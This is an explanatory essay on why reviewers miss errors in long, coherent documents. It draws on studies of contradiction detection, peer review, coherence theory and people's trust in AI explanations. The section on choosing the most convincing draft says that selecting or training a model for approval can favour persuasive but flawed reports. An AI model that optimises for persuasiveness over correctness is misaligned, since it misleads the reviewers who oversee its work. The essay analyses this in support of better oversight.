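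Many researchers have reproduced the Linda result, though they disagree about how often it reflects a real error. Some participants may take "probable" to mean "plausible", or assume that "bank teller" means a bank teller who is not a feminist. Far fewer make the mistake when the question is how many out of 100 women like Linda fit each description. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) designed experiments together to settle their disagreement, and found that asking "how many" does not always remove the effect.

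Suppose a long report recommends buying electric buses, and the recommendation depends on four figures, each with an independent 90% chance of being right. The chance that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Explaining the figures in detail does not lower that chance, because a one-line recommendation would depend on the same four figures. But readers will probably feel more certain of the detailed version, even though they have only learned how many things could be wrong.

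### A false premise and what follows from it

If the official believes the distance on page 4, that could also change how they judge later claims. In *Illusory implications*, Mikell and Powell (2025) tested whether merely seeing a false statement affects belief in other statements that follow from it or conflict with it. They wrote 24 pairs of statements about history, each with a false premise. In half of the pairs, the premise implied another false statement. For example, the premise that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903 implies that it continued during both world wars. In the other half, the premise contradicted a true statement. For example, the premise that no US astronauts have died since the Challenger explosion in 1986 contradicts the fact that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003.

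In the first experiment, most participants saw some of the premises in a true-or-false quiz, so they knew that some statements were false. After a break, they rated how true the related statements were. Those who had seen a premise gave higher ratings to statements that followed from it and lower ratings to statements that conflicted with it. The researchers worried that people might have been trying to stay consistent with their first answers, so in the second experiment participants rated only how interesting the premises were. In the third, they chose which of two statements an average person would find more believable, with a reminder each time that either could be false. The effect appeared again in both experiments.

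The researchers preregistered all three experiments, which each had between 286 and 475 participants after exclusions. This makes the evidence stronger than the older work on juries, but the effects were small. The statistical model's estimates were 0.17, 0.38 and 0.14, where zero means no effect. The 95% intervals for the first and third experiments only just excluded zero, and in a secondary analysis of the third, the interval included zero.

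Mikell and Powell argue that fluency alone cannot explain these results. If seeing a premise makes related ideas easier to process, all the related statements should seem truer. That could explain the higher ratings for the Tour de France during the wars, but not the lower ratings for the Columbia disaster. Fluency could account for those only if seeing the premise made the Columbia statement harder to process, and existing theories offer no mechanism for that. Both kinds of pairs also shared about a fifth of their words, so differences in familiar wording are unlikely to explain the results.

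An earlier experiment by Unkelbach and Rom supports the same conclusion. According to Mikell and Powell, participants responded faster to contradictions of statements they had seen than to entirely new statements, yet judged the contradictions less true. If ease of processing (fluency) alone determined their judgments, they should have judged the contradictions truer. Mikell and Powell conclude that people partly believe a statement just by considering it, and then reason from it. They accept that fluency contributes to the ordinary effect of repetition, but regard the effect on implications as separate.

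This could make an early error in a long report hard to notice. Someone who has partly accepted 60,000 kilometres on page 4 should find the payback time on page 19 more believable, because it follows from that figure, and conflicting information less believable, even if it is true. If the official read in an appendix that the buses spend most of the day parked, they might doubt the appendix rather than page 4. Engel, Glöckner and Timme describe a similar possibility in criminal trials in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*. People resolve conflicting evidence by making it cohere, so a tentative early interpretation could bias how they see later evidence, although the evidence they hear last could equally decide how they interpret the rest.

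Mikell and Powell tested pairs of short statements, not long documents, and told most participants that some statements were false. A report presents its premises as facts, so the closest comparison is a group of about 100 people in the first experiment who were told that all the premises were facts. Their belief in the premises rose by 1.19 on the model's scale, while their accuracy on the related statements fell by only 0.35. They apparently did not work out everything that followed from what they had accepted. Readers of the bus report don't have to, because pages 11, 19 and 28 spell out each consequence of the wrong distance.

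## Why readers miss errors in long documents

By page 19 of the bus report, the city official mainly remembers the gist: electric buses cost more to buy, each bus covers a long distance every year, and the yearly savings are large. The official mostly checks new sentences against this gist. A payback time of eight years fits it, so the official reads on.

### The reader's model of a text

Psychologists think of the gist as a mental model that readers build as they go. In Walter Kintsch's influential construction-integration model, each new phrase first calls up many related ideas, some of them useless. A sentence about turtles may remind readers that turtles walk slowly, even if the passage has nothing to do with speed. As Richter and Singer (2017) explain, the ideas with the most connections to one another then grow stronger while the rest fade, and the reader carries a few of the strongest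 forward to the next phrase. This keeps the mental model coherent and makes a long text manageable, but readers can lose a detail with few connections, such as a remark in an appendix that the buses spend most of the day parked.

Richter and Singer describe readers as continuously assessing whether a text is accurate and consistent, and psychologists call readers' checks on their own understanding comprehension monitoring. But readers aren't always aware of these checks. In one experiment in *Text validation*, people judged whether sentences were consistent with what they had just read, and overlooked almost half of the inconsistent ones. When the experimenter turned the same sentences into explicit questions, people did about as well on the inconsistent items as on the consistent ones. Apparently they had taken in the information they needed but failed to use it when judging the sentences.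 A reviewer who asks a specific question such as "how far does each bus drive?" may therefore catch more errors than one who asks whether the page seems right.

Otero and Kintsch (1992), in *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, gave people short paragraphs containing contradictory statements, and many readers didn't notice the contradiction. When these readers later tried to recall the paragraph, they often remembered only one of the statements or neither, or explained the conflict away. (Someone who read both 60,000 and 40,000 kilometres in the bus report might decide that one figure left out weekends.) Otero and Kintsch reproduced this pattern in a simulation by assuming that such readers trust their overall interpretation, or their prior beliefs, too strongly but otherwise read normally. On this account, good readers give important statements more weight than minor ones, and people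 miss contradictions when they do this too much. The simulation makes that explanation plausible, but other causes could produce the same pattern.

### The illusion of knowing

In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) tested whether readers who miss a contradiction at least sense that they haven't fully understood. Ninety-four psychology students each read three texts, on the Black Death, currency devaluation and politics in the media. Two of the three ended with adjacent sentences that contradicted each other. In the text on politics, one sentence reported frequent swings in voters' preferences, and the next explained "this stability".

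The students knew the texts could contain contradictions and had to find them and explain them in writing. They had practised on an example, could reread as much as they liked and had no time limit. Half of them read one-paragraph texts, and the other half read the same paragraphs after two introductory ones. The researchers wrote each contradiction two ways, once as a reference back to something already mentioned ("this stability") and once as new information ("thus stabilizing political opinions"). Each cell of the table covers 47 students, and "confident" means they rated their understanding at 3 or 4 on a four-point scale.

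| | One-paragraph text | Three-paragraph text |
|---|---|---|
| **Contradiction refers back** | 5 missed it, 3 of them confident | 17 missed it, 11 of them confident |
| **Contradiction appears as new information** | 15 missed it, 7 of them confident | 29 missed it, 24 of them confident |

In the worst case, 62% of students missed a contradiction between neighbouring sentences, and 51% missed it while believing they had understood the text well. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers who see a phrase like "this stability" look back for the stability and find swings instead. When the contradiction is presented as new information, readers have no reason to look back, so they add it to their understanding of the text. If the text has extra paragraphs, they can connect the new information to more places without comparing it with the previous sentence.

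Students' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the contradiction. Across all four cells, they rated their understanding as high in 80% of the cases where they found it and in 68% of the cases where they missed it. Glenberg and colleagues propose that readers assume they understand until something alerts them, such as an unfamiliar technical term. If so, readers of a smoothly written report could feel confident partly because so little in it alerts them.

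The texts were very short and covered only three topics, and the students expected a true-or-false test afterwards. The researchers suspect that introductory paragraphs might even help readers who are preparing for an essay question, because they would build a better overall framework. But the problem doesn't seem limited to short texts. In two earlier, unpublished studies, the same group used a 1,600-word text in which a late passage contradicted something readers should have inferred. More than 90% of readers were confident they understood that passage. The researchers interviewed readers in the second study, and none reported noticing the contradiction.

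### Contradictions in a published trial

Scientific papers also contain contradictions that reviewers and editors have let through. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* counted 131 of them in 50 unretracted reports, although the median report had none.

For *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (2015), Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues asked 260 people in seven countries to look for contradictions in the tables and figures of a report on a trial of a stem-cell treatment for heart failure. Half of the readers were medical students, and the rest included doctors, scientists and professors. The report contained 39 contradictions. It gave a figure of 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient makes up 0.5% of the group. It recorded a fall from 1,546 to 1,539 as a fall of 29.3. It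 also listed patients as attending examinations after they had died or dropped out.

On average, readers found 4.7% of the contradictions, and 62% of readers found none. Even the contradiction found most often was missed by 82% of readers. Many said afterwards that they had looked for the trial's conclusions or compared the two patient groups, and only 30% described searching both main tables for contradictions. It seems people who set out to look for errors can easily slip back into reading for the gist.

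The researchers chose this report for its many faults, and half of the readers were students, so 4.7% is not an estimate of how often professional reviewers catch an error.

### Planted errors in peer review

Professional reviewers do better, though they still miss most errors. Godlee and colleagues (1998) inserted eight errors into a paper that the BMJ, a medical journal, was about to publish, and sent it to the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the errors on average. Neither concealing the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a difference to this number. According to *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing*, several studies of this kind found that no reviewer caught every error and some caught none.

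A larger experiment at the BMJ used three reports of clinical trials, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analysed the results for 607 reviewers. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first report, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*, writes that between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each report and noted only about one of the five minor errors.

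Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how the researchers assigned participants to groups. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper had identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Reviewers were more likely to miss errors about the context of the study, possibly because randomisation is a standard item to check in any trial, whereas judging context requires knowledge of other research.

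Some reviewers may have stopped looking for errors, or stopped writing them down, once they had found enough to recommend rejection. In that case, the averages understate how many errors they could have found. But this can't explain why reviewers who did not recommend rejection missed errors, and those reviewers reported fewer errors than the others.

The reviewers' verdicts were better than their error counts. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) report that 76% of untrained reviewers recommended rejecting the second paper. The false positive rate for that group was therefore at most 24%, and probably lower, because some of the remaining reviewers asked for major revisions. A reviewer of a paper with nine major errors has nine chances to reach the right verdict. The bus report has only one error, so a reviewer who misses it will probably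 approve the report.

The same experiment tested whether training helps. One group of reviewers attended a one-day workshop, a second received a self-study package, and a third had no training. On the next paper, two to three months later, the workshop group found an average of 2.96 major errors, the self-study group 3.14 and the untrained group 2.13. By the third paper, about six months after training, the differences were smaller and no longer statistically reliable. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

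Training can also raise confidence more than skill. In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* (2017), Wong, Strowd and colleagues gave 78 trainee neurologists a series of papers with ten planted errors each, and assigned half of the trainees a mentor to discuss their reviews with. The mentored trainees felt they had learned more about research methods, but they did no better on a test of that knowledge, and their reviews were no better. Many participants dropped out, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

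### Why three reviewers miss what one misses

Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. A reviewer who finds 2.6 of nine errors misses any given error about 71% of the time, if all nine are equally hard to find. Three reviewers who work independently would then all miss it with probability

0.71³ ≈ 0.36.

Together they would miss about three of the nine errors, compared with more than six for a single reviewer.

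The true figure is worse because some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose that 70% of reviewers find each of three easy errors, while only one reviewer in twelve finds each of six hard ones. The average reviewer still finds 2.6 errors (3 × 0.7 + 6 × 1/12). But the chance that all three reviewers miss an error is 0.3³, or about 3%, for an easy one and (11/12)³, or about 77%, for a hard one. The average over all nine errors is 52%, compared with 36% if every error were equally hard to find, so the three reviewers together miss between four and five errors on average.

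Adding reviewers would not solve the problem quickly. Ten independent reviewers would together miss only 3% of the errors if every error were equally hard to find, but they would miss 28% in the uneven example. With three independent reviewers, the expected share of errors that all of them miss is the average of the cubed miss rates. This is at least as large as the cube of the average miss rate, and the two are equal only when every error is equally hard to find.

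The stem-cell trial shows that some errors can be much harder to find than others. If each reader had an independent 4.7% chance of finding each contradiction, the chance that all 260 would miss a given one would be about four in a million. Yet none of them noticed that the report implied that a patient scored −24.8 on a heart-failure severity scale that has no negative values. Cole and colleagues suggest that finding some discrepancies may take hundreds or thousands of readers.

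Reviewers may also lack independence because editors tend to choose them from the same field. They may have learned to check the same things and take the same things for granted. That would make them even more likely to miss the same errors, but the planted-error experiments did not measure how much more likely.

### Separating the causes

A reviewer can miss an error because the text's coherence misleads them, they are short of time, they lack expertise, or the paper doesn't contain the information they need. A count of missed errors doesn't show which of these causes was responsible, although the experiments' designs rule some of them out.

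Lack of time cannot fully explain why readers miss errors. Glenberg's students missed errors even though they could take as long as they wanted. In the BMJ experiment, trained reviewers found more errors without spending significantly longer on the paper. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* gives averages of 117 minutes with training and 108.5 without. In the stem-cell study, people who spent longer found more contradictions, but the correlation was only 0.22, and careful people may have chosen to take longer. None of these researchers randomly assigned people more or less reading time, which would measure its effect directly.

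It is harder to tell how much a lack of expertise explains missed errors. Subtracting 1,539 from 1,546 doesn't require a medical degree, and readers who had published more papers found only slightly more contradictions. For the BMJ experiment, the researchers chose trials about medical records and communication, which doctors in any specialty could follow, but the reviewers still differed in how much they knew about trial methods. Training helped, which suggests that some misses came from gaps in that knowledge, but it may also have worked by reminding reviewers what to look for.

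Missing information does not explain why readers missed errors in the studies of contradictions, because both halves of each contradiction were on the page. It may explain why peer reviewers miss some errors, particularly those about context. It is the main obstacle in the bus report, because readers cannot tell from the pages alone that the distance is wrong.

The effect of coherence itself is the least certain. Every reviewer in the BMJ experiments read a professionally written paper, and none read a clumsier version with the same errors. Glenberg and colleagues came closer to testing this by changing how a contradictory sentence connected to the text before it, but they did not vary the coherence of the whole text.

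A paper's reported result can also affect how many errors reviewers find. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a randomised trial in which Emerson and colleagues sent each of 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a trial report. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between treatments. Reviewers detected more errors in the no-difference version and gave the positive version higher marks for its methods, which were the same in both. Because reviewers were assigned at random, differences in time or expertise are unlikely to explain these results, so the reported finding must have affected how closely reviewers looked or what they counted as an error.

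However, a positive result is different from a coherent text. Reviewers may have been pleased to see a treatment work, or may have searched the other version for a flaw that would explain why it hadn't. To measure the effect of coherence, researchers would have to plant the same errors in two versions of a long paper that differ only in how well their parts fit together, then count the errors reviewers find in each.

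## When coherence is evidence of correctness

Reviewers miss many errors in well-written documents, but they might miss even more if they ignored coherence, because the same habits tend to produce coherent work and correct work. An author who checks figures against their sources will usually also notice when page 19 contradicts page 4. Careless authors often reveal their errors, because a few unrelated mistakes can easily produce a contradiction, which proves that something in the text is wrong.

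In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) argue that coherence is probably the best guide people have when they lack more direct evidence of truth. The city official, who has 30 pages but no mileage records, is in that position. Coherence is a less reliable guide when flawed reports are often coherent too.

### Coherence in Bayes' rule

Suppose that half of the reports a reviewer receives are correct. If 90% of the correct reports and 30% of the flawed ones read coherently, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a coherent report is correct:

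P(correct | coherent) = (0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.75.

If the figures are 95% and 85% instead, the chance is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 0.53.

Correct reports are now slightly more likely to be coherent, but a reviewer can learn almost nothing from coherence, because most flawed reports are coherent too. How much the reviewer can learn depends on the ratio of the two percentages, a simple measure of cue validity. The ratio is 3 for 90% and 30%, but only about 1.12 for 95% and 85%. Finding a report coherent multiplies the odds that it is correct by this ratio. If 80% of reports are correct, as in the example of Ana and Ben, a ratio of 3 raises the chance that a coherent report is correct to 92%, while a ratio of 1.12 raises it only to 82%.

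Incoherence can remain a useful warning even when coherence is nearly worthless as evidence of correctness. If 95% of correct reports and 85% of flawed ones read coherently, then 5% of correct reports and 15% of flawed ones don't. If half of all reports are correct, an incoherent report has only a 25% chance of being correct, so the reviewer has good reason to look closely. But a reviewer who rejects only the incoherent reports will still accept 85% of the flawed ones.

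### When agreement among witnesses counts

Coherence can be much stronger evidence when the statements that fit together come from different people. In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis considered unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. He argued that false witnesses would rarely pick the same false story by chance, because there are so many to choose from (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*).

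The official could use this logic to check the distance on page 4. Suppose there are ten equally likely figures, and the official asks two depot managers separately. Each manager gives the right figure half the time and otherwise picks one of the nine wrong figures at random. One manager's answer has a 50% chance of being right. If both managers give the same figure, the chance that it is right is

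(0.1 × 0.5²) / (0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × (0.5/9)²) = 0.90.

A third manager who gives the same figure raises the chance to about 99%.

Agreement adds no evidence if the managers are only guessing. A guesser is as likely to name a figure when it is wrong as when it is right, so even three identical guesses leave the figure's probability at 10%. Olsson proved this for independent reports in general in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002). Lewis had held that each witness needs some credibility to begin with, while another philosopher, Laurence BonJour, had argued in 1985 that agreement among independent witnesses was enough. Olsson's proof settled the dispute in Lewis's favour, at least under the usual definition of independence.

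Agreement also adds nothing if one manager copies the other. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, use a murder as an example. One source reports that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together well, but this means little if the sources agreed on the story beforehand, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the knife and the affair from it.

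Olsson notes that if one report slightly influences another, the effect of their agreement is weakened but not removed. In the depot example, though, even a 10% chance that the second manager repeats the first one's answer lowers the chance that two matching answers are right from 90% to 79%. A 50% chance of copying lowers it to 59%, which is not much better than one manager's answer alone.

### Why no measure of coherence always tracks probability

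Even when sources are independent and partly reliable, a more coherent set of claims is not always more likely to be true. *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2006) demonstrates this by comparing sets of three claims. Suppose Report A and Report B each contain three claims, each supported by a different source, and all the sources are independent and equally reliable. Before hearing from the sources, a reader thinks each report has a 5% chance of being entirely true. The reports differ only in how many of their claims are likely to be false.

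| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| **No claim is false** | 5% | 5% |
| **Exactly one is false** | 30% | 20% |
| **Exactly two are false** | 10% | 70% |
| **All three are false** | 55% | 5% |
| **Chance that all are true, after highly reliable sources confirm them** | 61% | 65% |
| **Chance that all are true, after less reliable sources confirm them** | 17% | 15% |

Bovens and Hartmann calculate the chance that all n claims are true, once the sources have confirmed them, as

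P* = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ).

Here aᵢ is the initial probability that exactly i claims are false, and x is the chance that a source confirms a false claim divided by the chance that it confirms a true one. For the highly reliable sources x is 0.1, so two false claims get a weight of only 0.01. The main risk is then a single false claim, which is more likely in Report A. For the less reliable sources x is 0.5, so two false claims get a weight of 0.25. This counts against Report B, which initially had a 70% chance of containing exactly two false claims.

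Suppose a measure of coherence depends only on the initial probabilities of the claims. If it ranks Report A as more coherent, the more coherent report is less likely to be true when the sources are highly reliable. If it ranks Report B as more coherent, the same problem arises when the sources are less reliable. Ranking the reports equally doesn't help, because their chances of being true differ in both cases. So no such measure can guarantee that a more coherent set of claims is more likely to be true, even when the sets being compared have equally reliable sources and the same initial probability as a whole.

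*The Impossibility of Coherence* (Olsson, 2005) gives another proof, using only two witnesses who say the same thing. The witnesses may or may not be reliable, and their agreement can change how much a listener trusts them. In each comparison, Olsson fixes the initial probability that they are reliable but varies the initial probability of what they say. He shows that any coherence measure that gives different scores in such cases will sometimes give the higher score to the less probable story.

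Coherentists, who hold that beliefs can justify one another by fitting together, question several assumptions behind these proofs. Some doubt that coherence depends only on probabilities. Paul Thagard, for example, defines it partly by how well claims explain one another. Others object to what the proofs hold constant. In a review of Olsson's *Against Coherence*, Huemer (2006) points to Tomoji Shogenji's measure of coherence, which divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their individual probabilities. If the individual probabilities stay the same, a higher score means the whole set is more likely to be true. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that holding enough things constant could make coherence track truth by definition.

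Bovens and Hartmann prefer to drop the idea that every pair of sets can be ranked by coherence. On their account, neither Report A nor Report B is more coherent than the other. One set is more coherent than another only if it scores higher at every level of reliability, and such a set is also more likely to be true, other things being equal. They conclude that coherence still gives a reason to believe a story, though perhaps not a sufficient one.

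Some evidence also suggests that the exceptions are uncommon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Staffan Angere ran computer simulations in which higher coherence went with higher probability in most cases, for almost all established measures of coherence. Roche, in *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence*, argues that coherence always implies some increase in the probability of truth, though it may be small. These replies make a good case for treating coherence among independent sources as a fallible guide, but they are of limited help with a report that has only one author.

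### A report with one author

Huemer compares several witnesses who tell the same unlikely story with one witness who repeats it several times. The claims are identical, but only the agreement among several witnesses is impressive. He uses the example to argue that coherence can depend on the sources of claims as well as their content. Even someone who defines coherence by content alone can accept that repetition by one witness is weak evidence.

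Olsson remarks that a well-written novel can be more coherent than reality. The later pages of the bus report also fit together, but their results all derive from the distance on page 4, much as the witnesses inferred both the knife and the affair from the jacket. The fit shows that the model did the later steps consistently, but it isn't separate evidence that the distance is right.

Coherence in a single author's work can still be evidence of care, and an author who is careful with arithmetic may also be careful with sources. The earlier Bayes calculation applies to this kind of evidence, and its ratio depends on how strongly care in writing correlates with care about facts.

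Parts of an AI-written report can also have independent support. If the transit agency's records, the buses' maintenance logs and their fuel purchases all indicate about 40,000 kilometres a year, their agreement should be strong evidence for that figure, even if one model collected all three. But the official would need to know that the model used three separate sources and didn't adjust one to match another. If the official ran the model again and got the same answer, that would be weaker evidence, because the model might have found the same misleading web page twice.

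### Cues learned from human authors

People learned to associate polished work with careful work by reading what other people wrote, and the association may not hold for AI models. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes such a cue in mathematics, which it calls a proof's "smell". Experienced mathematicians often sense whether a proof is convincing before they have checked its steps.

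When the author is human, how convincing a proof seems is often informative about whether it is correct. Mathematicians with good intuition tend to write convincing proofs that are largely correct, with errors that someone can usually fix. Those without it tend to leave enough superficial faults to make a reader suspicious. A good proof also explains how it overcomes the main difficulty and which steps are routine. One wrong sign can invalidate a long calculation, but the argument is more likely to be repairable if its strategy is clear. Mathematicians rely on this impression more as proofs get longer. In some fields, papers routinely exceed a hundred pages, and referees don't always check every line.

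AI-written proofs can mislead this sense of smell because they can look flawless and still be wrong. In early 2026, Klowden and Tao gave the example of a proof that treats all odd numbers as prime, a mistake that mathematicians learn to avoid early in their training. Models have improved a great deal since then, but subtler errors can be harder to notice, such as the wrong sign that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts in October.

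A proof can also be correct without smelling right. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, solved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that a computer check confirmed were correct, even though they contained redundant or inexplicable steps. Klowden and Tao also expect that models trained only for formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs, which resemble good human writing and pass computer checks but offer little insight. They write from experience and do not measure how often smell misleads mathematicians.

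Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found a similar change in a different cue, the complexity of scientific writing. They measured complexity by sentence length and syllables per word, and used word patterns in abstracts to identify papers probably written with AI help. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, except among the AI-assisted papers, where they were less likely to be. The same reversal appeared in expert reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2024.

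Complexity is different from coherence, and long words and sentences usually make a text less fluent. Publication is only a rough sign of quality. The researchers do not claim that AI use caused the reversal, because authors who used AI may have differed from those who didn't. Their data end in June 2024. But the result shows that a feature associated with better human-written papers can be associated with weaker AI-assisted ones. Reviewers apparently did not give AI-assisted papers higher marks just for complex prose, which is mildly encouraging.

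### Choosing the most convincing draft

Coherence also becomes less informative when someone uses it to choose which work a reviewer sees. Suppose a model writes several drafts of each report and submits a coherent one if there is one. For half of the reports it has found the right data and all its drafts are correct, and for the rest it has found the wrong data and all its drafts are flawed. Each correct draft has a 90% chance of reading coherently, and each flawed draft has a 30% chance, independently of the other drafts.

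| Drafts per report | Correct reports that arrive coherent | Flawed reports that arrive coherent | Chance that a coherent report is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 66% | 60% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 97% | 51% |

With n drafts, the chance that at least one flawed draft reads coherently is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. Choosing among drafts removed most of the incoherent ones that would have made the reviewer suspicious, though it did not make any report less accurate.

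Choosing a coherent draft does improve accuracy if some drafts are correct and others are not. If each of ten drafts has an independent 50% chance of being correct, choosing a coherent one gives a correct report about 75% of the time. Almost every report the reviewer receives is then coherent, so coherence is not further evidence of correctness. A reviewer who started from 75% and applied the old ratio of 3 again would arrive at 90%, which is too high.

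Selecting more strongly for persuasiveness can make the chosen report less likely to be correct than an average draft. An honest report may contain awkward details, such as a note that two sources disagree about a distance, and leaving them out could make it more persuasive. Suppose half of all drafts are correct, and 2% of the correct drafts and 6% of the flawed ones are exceptionally persuasive. The most persuasive of 200 drafts will almost certainly be one of these exceptionally persuasive ones, so it will have only a 25% chance of being correct. Training a model for approval can similarly favor persuasive but flawed reports.

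### How length changes the odds

A long report gives its author many chances to make a mistake. If a report contains 200 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

On average, two of the claims will be false. To have a 95% chance of containing no false claims, the report would need an error rate of about one in 3,900 claims. Coherence doesn't solve this problem. If the report reads coherently, the chance that every claim is true rises from 13% to 32% when the ratio is 3, but only to about 15% when the ratio is 1.12.

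Adding claims can make a report more coherent but less likely to be entirely true. The philosophers Peter Klein and Ted Warfield illustrated this in 1994 with a detective who has strong evidence that a Mr Dunnit committed a murder. But a credible witness reports seeing Dunnit two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. A twin would explain the conflict, but the story now includes another claim that could be false. People who commit the conjunction fallacy overlook this kind of added risk.

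Klein and Warfield's argument leaves out the effect of new evidence. Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson showed in 2002 that when new reports support the additions to a story, the longer, more coherent version can be more probable than the shorter one was before the reader had those reports. But if a model adds an explanation without new evidence, the longer account cannot be more probable than the shorter one.

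The 13% figure holds only if errors occur independently, but in real reports they often occur together, as in the bus report. If each claim is still 99% likely to be true, clustering means that more reports contain no errors, but those with errors contain more of them. Many errors also do not affect the conclusion. If a recommendation depends on only four of the 200 claims, and each is independently 99% likely to be true, there is about a 96% chance that all four are true. A reviewer with limited time would therefore do better to find and check those four claims than to judge how well all 200 fit together.

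## Experiments on AI answers: length, explanations and training for approval

Since 2023, researchers have tested how well people judge AI answers by showing them answers the researchers already knew were right or wrong. Most of these answers were no longer than a paragraph, so the experiments can't show directly how people would judge the 30-page bus report. But they show how readers respond to an AI model's explanation when they can't easily check it.

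### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people questions with an AI model's answer and explanation, and asked them how likely each answer was to be correct. Each person judged 40 answers, either to trivia questions or to multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and history. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now several generations old.

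The researchers compared people's confidence with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. Their "calibration gap" concerns whether confidence matches accuracy. If people are 90% confident on average in a group of answers and only 60% of those answers are correct, their confidence is off by 30 percentage points. The calibration error averages these differences over groups of answers with similar confidence:

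calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. The calibration gap is the difference between people's error and the model's.

The "discrimination gap" concerns how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. Someone who says "55%" for every answer from a model that is right 55% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Like Ben's approval of the 100 reports, those ratings don't help anyone find the flawed work.

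The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on discrimination, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. People were also overconfident about the multiple-choice answers. The researchers had chosen questions across the whole range of model confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly, so people who expected higher accuracy would have been overconfident for that reason alone. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

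In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the models wrote explanations of different lengths. Depending on the model, the typical long explanation had 64 to 115 words and the typical short one had 24 to 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Different people saw the same question with explanations of different lengths. They were more confident when the explanation was longer, but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest version, which is not a reliable difference.

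AI judges show a similar effect. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues gave them well-written explanations of energy forecasts. The explanations made the judges more confident but no more accurate, and a test with placebo explanations suggested that the mere presence of text caused the extra confidence.

In the Steyvers experiment, people were much less confident in answers whose explanations began "I am not sure" than in those whose explanations began "I am sure". The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matched its own confidence, by keeping only the ratings in which the two agreed. Both gaps narrowed. Participants still didn't choose better answers to the multiple-choice questions, because they could tell that an answer was doubtful without knowing the right one. The same warning would be more useful to a reviewer who can look things up.

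A smaller experiment found no steady effect of length. For *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), Friedman, Wang and colleagues asked 24 people to judge 15 GPT-5 answers to critical-thinking questions, each between 42 and 150 words long. The researchers had introduced an error into seven of the answers by changing the final yes-or-no conclusion but not the reasoning before it. Their statistical model implies a false positive rate of 75% for short answers, 46% for medium and 69% for long.

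Medium length may not be the reason for the lower figure. The 95% interval for medium answers runs from 29% to 64%, which overlaps the intervals for the other two groups. Each group contained different questions and, on average, fewer than three planted errors, so one or two unusually obvious errors could have produced the result. Steyvers and colleagues provide better evidence about length because they varied it for the same questions.

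The planted errors are more informative because they made the answers incoherent. The reasoning supported one conclusion, but the final line gave the other. Some participants noticed "a switch at the end", but people apparently still accepted most of the flawed answers, both short and long. Glenberg's students similarly missed contradictions between neighbouring sentences.

### When the explanation is wrong

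*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured how much explanations help readers when they are right and mislead them when they are wrong. Eighty people judged whether factual claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw relevant Wikipedia passages, an explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) of why the claim was true or false, or both. A fifth group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing for the claim and one against it.

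ChatGPT gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows participants' accuracy separately for the claims ChatGPT got right and those it got wrong.

| What participants saw | ChatGPT's verdict was right | ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
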